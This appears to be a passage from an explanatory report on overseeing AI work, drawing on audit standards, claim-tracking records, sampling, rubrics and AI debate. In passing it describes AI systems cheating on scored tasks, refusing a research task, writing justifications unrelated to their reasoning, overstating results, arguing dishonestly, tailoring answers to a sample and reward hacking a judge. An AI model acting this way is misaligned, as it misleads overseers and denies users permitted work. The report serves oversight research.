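Advice can also change the outcome or hide it. If an AI system advises a client not to sign a contract and the client doesn't sign, nobody learns how the contract would have worked out. A lender who follows an AI system's advice sees only whether the approved applicants repay. The system could recommend rejecting hundreds of applicants who would have repaid and still have an excellent record. To detect these errors, the lender would have to approve some of the rejected applicants at random, and would lose money if the system was right about them.

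Track records are also less useful when outcomes are slow. The first women joined MASAI in April 2021, and the results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. A language model with a five-year record would be long out of date, and its replacement might have different weaknesses. An overseer can ask for forecasts that can be checked sooner, such as how many people will apply for job training by March. Good short-term forecasts are some evidence of competence, but they don't settle whether employers will want the skills taught in that training in three years.

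### A test of research judgment by results

Choosing which experiment to run next is a typical expert judgment, and it can take years to learn whether the choice was a good one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids this wait by using eight AI research tasks that produce results within hours. The tasks involve work such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and each has a numerical score.

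The model under test decides what experiments to run and interprets the results, while the same separate coding agent does the programming in every run. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. The final score comes from test data that the model cannot access. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. The researchers compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task.

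The comparison measures how much computing the expert and the model each need to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused to do one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes the result. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

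The model's choices of experiments led to good results on hidden data, and checking this didn't require reconstructing why it preferred one experiment to another. Those results are a reasonable basis for letting it choose experiments in similar projects, even though no one can rerun the judgment itself. They don't show that any single choice was good. The efficiency figures for individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude, so an average of 2.3 is compatible with poor judgment on a particular problem.

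Scoring by results also works only if the model can't get a good score by cheating. An AI auditor checked every run for cheating, and the researchers reviewed whatever it flagged. The auditor flagged none of Opus 5.5's final submissions, but it was built on Opus 5.5, and a model may well overlook kinds of cheating that it would rate as acceptable.

The tasks were unusually well suited to this kind of scoring. In ordinary research, people often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two other Claude models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The experts knew the scoring method, so the test doesn't show how people would have performed without it.

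The transcripts also show that Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, a weakness that isn't visible in the average. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. An overseer might therefore let a model like Claude Fable 5.1 choose the experiments but insist on repeat runs before believing a small improvement.

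TasteVal gives every model its research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can pick problems worth solving. Choosing a problem usually produces no quick result to score, so researchers measure agreement with expert judgment instead. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, each labeled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.54 if chance agreement is 50%. Matching every label would show that a model can predict these researchers' preferences, but someone would have to carry out the proposals to learn whether the preferred ones lead to better research.

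## Working papers, sampling and argued review

Financial auditors have long given opinions on work that is part arithmetic and part judgment. A bank's accounts, for example, include sums that anyone can redo and a forecast of how many borrowers won't repay, and the auditor rarely has time to check every entry. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has detailed rules for such audits, several of which would also suit an overseer of AI work.

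### Redoing the sums and challenging the assumptions

*AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, distinguishes recalculation, which is checking the arithmetic, from reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure that the company's staff carried out. If a bank employee compared each recorded loan with the signed contract, for example, the auditor might compare some of the loans again. Rerunning an AI system's code is closer to recalculation. If a loan amount was mistyped, every rerun would repeat the error, but an overseer who went back to the contracts could find it.

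Under the standard, evidence that auditors obtain directly counts as more reliable than evidence they get second-hand, and asking staff is not enough on its own. More evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, so ten matching reruns on a doubtful data file are little better evidence than one.

Suppose a bank has lent $500 million. It expects 4% of the money to be in loans that default, and expects to lose 30% of that part. Its loan-loss allowance, the amount it sets aside for bad loans, is

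$500 million × 0.04 × 0.30 = $6 million

The auditor can redo this sum in seconds, but the answer is only as accurate as the 4% and the 30%. If 7% is a better forecast of defaults, the allowance should be $10.5 million.

*AS 2501*, the PCAOB's standard on estimates, lets the auditor use one or more of three approaches. The auditor can test the bank's own process, including whether the 4% is consistent with the state of the economy and the bank's past losses. The auditor can also make an independent estimate, which may be a range if it contains only reasonable outcomes. If the auditor thinks defaults will be between 5% and 7%, the range is $7.5 million to $10.5 million, and the bank has to explain why its figure is lower. The third approach is to look at what happened after the accounts closed. The January bankruptcy of a borrower who had stopped paying in December is evidence about the December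 estimate, but a January fire at a borrower's factory probably isn't.

In the PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), staff write that a common deficiency they have seen at firms that audit smaller companies is testing an estimate's main assumptions only by asking about them or redoing the calculation. They also warn that auditors may anchor on the company's figure and give too much weight to evidence that supports it. An overseer who sees the AI system's answer first runs the same risk.

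### Working papers a newcomer can follow

Auditors keep a file of what they did, known as working papers. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the file must contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions, and to tell who did the work, who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor here is someone who understands auditing and has studied the company's industry, so the file doesn't have to explain the basics of auditing.

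Auditors have to write down more when a task requires more judgment. The file must include significant information that contradicts the final conclusion, and any disagreement within the team about important matters. If someone later doubts that the auditors did a piece of work, the auditors' spoken assurance isn't enough. They have 14 days after releasing their report to complete the file. After that they can't delete anything, and whoever adds a document has to give their name, the date and the reason.

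An AI system that tested a drug on 20 outcomes could not have handed over only the script for sleep under these rules. The other 19 results contradict the conclusion, so they would belong in the file. An overseer can test whether the file is good enough by asking a specialist who had no part in the project to explain from it how the AI system reached its conclusion.

A specialist may understand the reasoning and still disagree with it. An AI system can also write a tidy justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer, so records made during the work are better evidence than a memo written afterwards.

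### Records for individual claims

An AI agent can make thousands of model and tool calls in one project, and a reader with a complete log of them may still be unable to tell what supports a particular sentence in the report. In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose giving each claim its own record. The record contains a link to the evidence, the value the agent took from it, and the verdict of whoever or whatever checked the claim.

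In one example, a draft reports a result of 87.4. The claim's record points to the table of results from the seventh run, where the value is 84.7, and a numerical checker has marked the claim as failed. A reviewer can list all the failed claims and find this one without reading the log. The record also gives the checker's version, since a later version might give a different result.

Every claim in the final report needs a link to evidence, a failed check or a label saying it is unsupported. If new evidence contradicts a claim, the checker adds a new verdict and keeps the old one, much as auditors may add to a closed file but not delete from it. The proposal is still unproven in practice. Yin and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers find unsupported claims faster with these records than with the best existing records. They also stress that a record doesn't make a claim true.

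An audit of a system that keeps similar records suggests that such records save checking time. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* compares the developers' own system, Xcientist, with three others. Within a fixed budget, the auditor could not verify 7.2% of the claim records from Xcientist, compared with 42% to 59% from the other systems. Each system made different claims, so the comparison is rough.

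An AI model with web access then looked for more evidence on the 198 records that the first audit had left open. It found support for 135 and contradictions in 35, and couldn't settle 28. Most of the claims that had looked doubtful were therefore probably fine, but the overseer couldn't have known this from the original files. When people reviewed 20 of the automatic verdicts, they kept 14 and changed six, five of them after recovering missing run records.

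### When the citation is right and the conclusion is wrong

A claim can cite a real paper that doesn't support it. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, trace this partly to how AI agents search. The search software looks for text on a similar topic, so a search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" returns papers that mention X and Y, whether they found that the treatment worked, found that it failed or studied something else. They cite an evaluation in which 40% to 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. Experts confirmed 82% of the statements that Kosmos based on literature.

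*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a writing system that separately records whether each sentence's citation is correct and whether the source supports the sentence. It also checks whether the wording is as cautious as the evidence requires.

Accurate evidence may still not support a paper's conclusion. Rasheed and colleagues describe a project in which The AI Scientist set out to reduce the resources needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Its new method was more accurate but took more resources to run. The paper still claimed "improved training efficiency", with the accuracy figures as its main evidence. A claim-level record could link each of those figures to the right experiment, and a rerun could reproduce them all, but someone would still have to notice that they measured accuracy rather than efficiency.

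*ScientistOne* (2026) requires a chain of evidence for four types of claim that current tools can check. Other types, such as qualitative observations, still need expert or subjective judgment.

### How many claims to check

A list of claims lets the overseer draw some at random. Suppose a fraction *f* of the claims is wrong and the overseer checks *n* of them. Each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a correct claim, so the probability that all *n* do is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one error is therefore

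1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The table shows how many checks it takes for this to reach 95%.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

For small error rates, the number of claims to check is about 3 ÷ *f*. Finding rare errors this way takes many checks, and a typical Kosmos report, with 75 to 100 claims, has fewer than the 149 needed.

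If an overseer checks 59 claims and finds no errors, the report may still contain some. But if 5% or more of the claims had been wrong, the overseer would have had at least a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

The formula treats each draw as independent, which is nearly true when the list is long. On a short list, each correct claim the overseer sets aside makes the next draw more likely to be a wrong one. If five of 100 claims are wrong, the overseer needs 45 checks instead of 59 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

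The sample also has to be drawn at random, and the AI system mustn't be able to predict which items will be chosen. Auditors often select unusual or high-value items instead, which is a sensible way to look for problems, but under AS 1105 they can't project the results from those items to the rest of the accounts.

The most doubtful assumption is that the checker recognises an error when they see one. If they recognise only a fraction *r* of the errors, the probability of finding at least one falls to

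1 − (1 − *r* × *f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 5% and the checker recognises half the errors, 59 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one, and it takes 119 to get back to 95%. Even these figures assume the checker misses errors at random. If the report's errors are all of a kind the checker never notices, checking every claim won't reveal them.

Random sampling also treats all claims as equally important. In the city's job-training memo, the claim about extra earnings matters far more than the claim about how many people enrolled. The memo has only eight claims, so the overseer should check them all. For a longer report, it makes sense to rerun everything a machine can rerun, check each claim on which the conclusion depends, and sample the rest. AS 1105 similarly suggests that auditors may test every item when the items are few and large or when software can do the testing.

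### Grading with a rubric

Some claims are hard to mark as simply right or wrong. For example, a reviewer might need to decide how well a report addresses its limitations. A rubric breaks such a judgment into criteria and explains how to score each, so that different graders at least consider the same things.

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train an AI agent called Faraday. Each task gave the agent a scientific paper with one figure removed and an hour to recreate the figure through its own experiments. The full experiment was often too big to finish in that time, so the agent had to design a faithful smaller version. An exact match with the original figure therefore wasn't a suitable test.

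One AI model wrote a rubric for each task. A second model then had ten minutes to examine the agent's files, and could rerun the agent's code. It scored each attempt from 0 to 1 on five things: how closely the figure matched, how well the result supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper described, how well the agent had used its computing time, and whether the agent had behaved honestly. The final score was the average of the five, which can hide a serious fault. An attempt that scored 0 for honesty and 1 for everything else would get 0.8.

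To see whether the scores reflected expert opinion, Falck and colleagues asked 20 researchers who had PhDs or were studying for them to rank attempts from best to worst. They wanted to capture the researchers' tacit knowledge, so they did not require them to follow the rubric and told them to use their own judgment of what a faithful replication should look like. From 117 rankings, Falck and colleagues conclude that the AI judge agrees with human assessments of quality.

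Machine learning papers are a favourable case because the judge can inspect code and compare figures. Agreement seems to be lower when the criteria call for more interpretation, as it was between the two people who labelled AI research systems for Ding and colleagues. The same survey mentions ChemCrow, an early AI chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded the work. GPT-4 is now very old, and it isn't clear how quickly current models' agreement falls as the criteria require more interpretation.

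An overseer can measure this for their own work by having experts grade a random sample without seeing the AI judge's scores. The overseer should compare the two sets of scores one criterion at a time, because close agreement on whether the code runs could otherwise hide wide disagreement on whether the experiment was worth doing.

### Debate between AI systems

A grader using a rubric still has to judge the whole piece of work. In a debate, two AI systems argue about the work until they reach a disagreement small enough for a person to settle. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018.

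Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate argued review with a software example. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first explains the function step by step. The second disputes a single step, which relies on a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live program uses a different version. A person can look up the version without reading the rest of the change.

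This works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. Suppose a dishonest AI system claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The dishonest system divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. Its opponent knows that at least one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which. If the opponent challenges the wrong range, the dishonest system can defend a true claim and win. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also come up in debates between people.

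Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to let the opponent express uncertainty. One AI system, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, gives probabilities:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
2. The prover splits the question into a few smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true.
3. The prover picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
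4. They repeat the second and third steps with that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

In the last round, the prover's reward is

direction × (verdict − probability)

The direction is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The verdict is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if false. In earlier rounds, the prover earns rewards in a similar way by spotting when the estimator's new probabilities are inconsistent with its previous probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

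Suppose the prover makes ten claims that a person could judge directly. One is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one at random and says "too low", its average reward is

0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0

The prover also scores 0 on average if it says "too high". It has hidden the flaw so well that it can't gain from it. The estimator only needed to state sensible odds, not find the false claim.

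### What the proof assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep the prover from gaining, on average, by giving wrong answers. Correct answers win only if the prover can split the question into smaller claims it can answer, and if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in those claims don't add up to a large error in the conclusion.

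An argument with more parts can be more stable if it doesn't need every part to be right. If a conclusion depends on ten steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and fails if any one of them is wrong, it can have up to a 10% chance of failing. Suppose instead that 40 of 60 studies found that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies did. Critics would have to overturn at least ten of the 40 to remove the majority. If each has a 1% chance of being overturned, the expected number is 0.4, so the chance of losing ten or more is at most 0.4 ÷ 10, or 4%.

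The protocol can reject a correct argument if the argument is unstable. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debaters could supply formal Lean proofs for mathematical claims and debate the rest.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a particular verdict can still be wrong. It also assumes that training teaches both systems to play the game well. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed it, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

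Debate also depends on having an AI system that argues for the right answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement for calculations that combine many separate judgments and whose result would stay the same if a small share of those judgments changed. Such a calculation gives a wrong result only if more than that share of the judgments is false, so a random sample will probably include a false one. The overseer restores the AI system to a saved state before each question to keep it from tailoring its answers to the sample. The method fails if the system can keep notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't reset.

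In a test with a simple image classifier in place of a human judge, about 76 checks were enough even for a calculation that used 67 million judgments.

### Experiments with people and AI judges

The latest experiments test simpler forms of debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half the people started with a false belief about the topic.

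Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser, which defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Such a comparison can be unfair to the adviser, which may have to defend an answer it wouldn't have given (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). Even after debate, people chose the false statement more than 40% of the time.

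AI judges started with much better answers and had less room to improve. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Debate may be more useful in training, where a model can learn to please an AI judge without giving better answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment with a deliberately weakened judge. Accuracy was lowest when the judge saw only the answer, higher when a critic responded to it, and highest when the system that gave the answer could reply to the critic. With this reply, the weakened judge did nearly as well as the normal judge did without it. But the judges sometimes merely repeated one side's reasoning or gave in too easily to the other side.

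### When the last step is a judgment

All these forms of debate take the judge's final verdict as the truth. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of claim, a debater can learn to steer the argument towards it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this problem open. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that a varied jury would be harder to exploit. Their best result with people, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%, came from a weighted combination of several judges' votes. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, a minority that was right gave up its answer more often than a minority that was wrong corrected itself.

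Suppose two AI systems debate whether local employers will still want the job-training programme's skills in three years. They might agree on the current vacancies and narrow the dispute to whether the area's largest employer will build the warehouse it has announced. The council can't settle that by rerunning steps, but auditors are used to similar questions. When an estimate depends on a company's intentions, the auditor should, under AS 2501, consider whether the company has carried out its past plans, what its written plans and stated reasons are, and whether it has the money and legal permission to go ahead. Most of that is in documents the council can read.

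Someone still has to weigh the documents and decide whether to believe the employer. Like the auditors, the council would file its verdict with the reasons, the evidence against it and the name of anyone who disagreed. Three years later, it could check whether the warehouse had opened. Debate may not narrow a disagreement about whether higher wages matter more than a new bus route at all, because the two systems could agree on every fact and the council would still have to choose.
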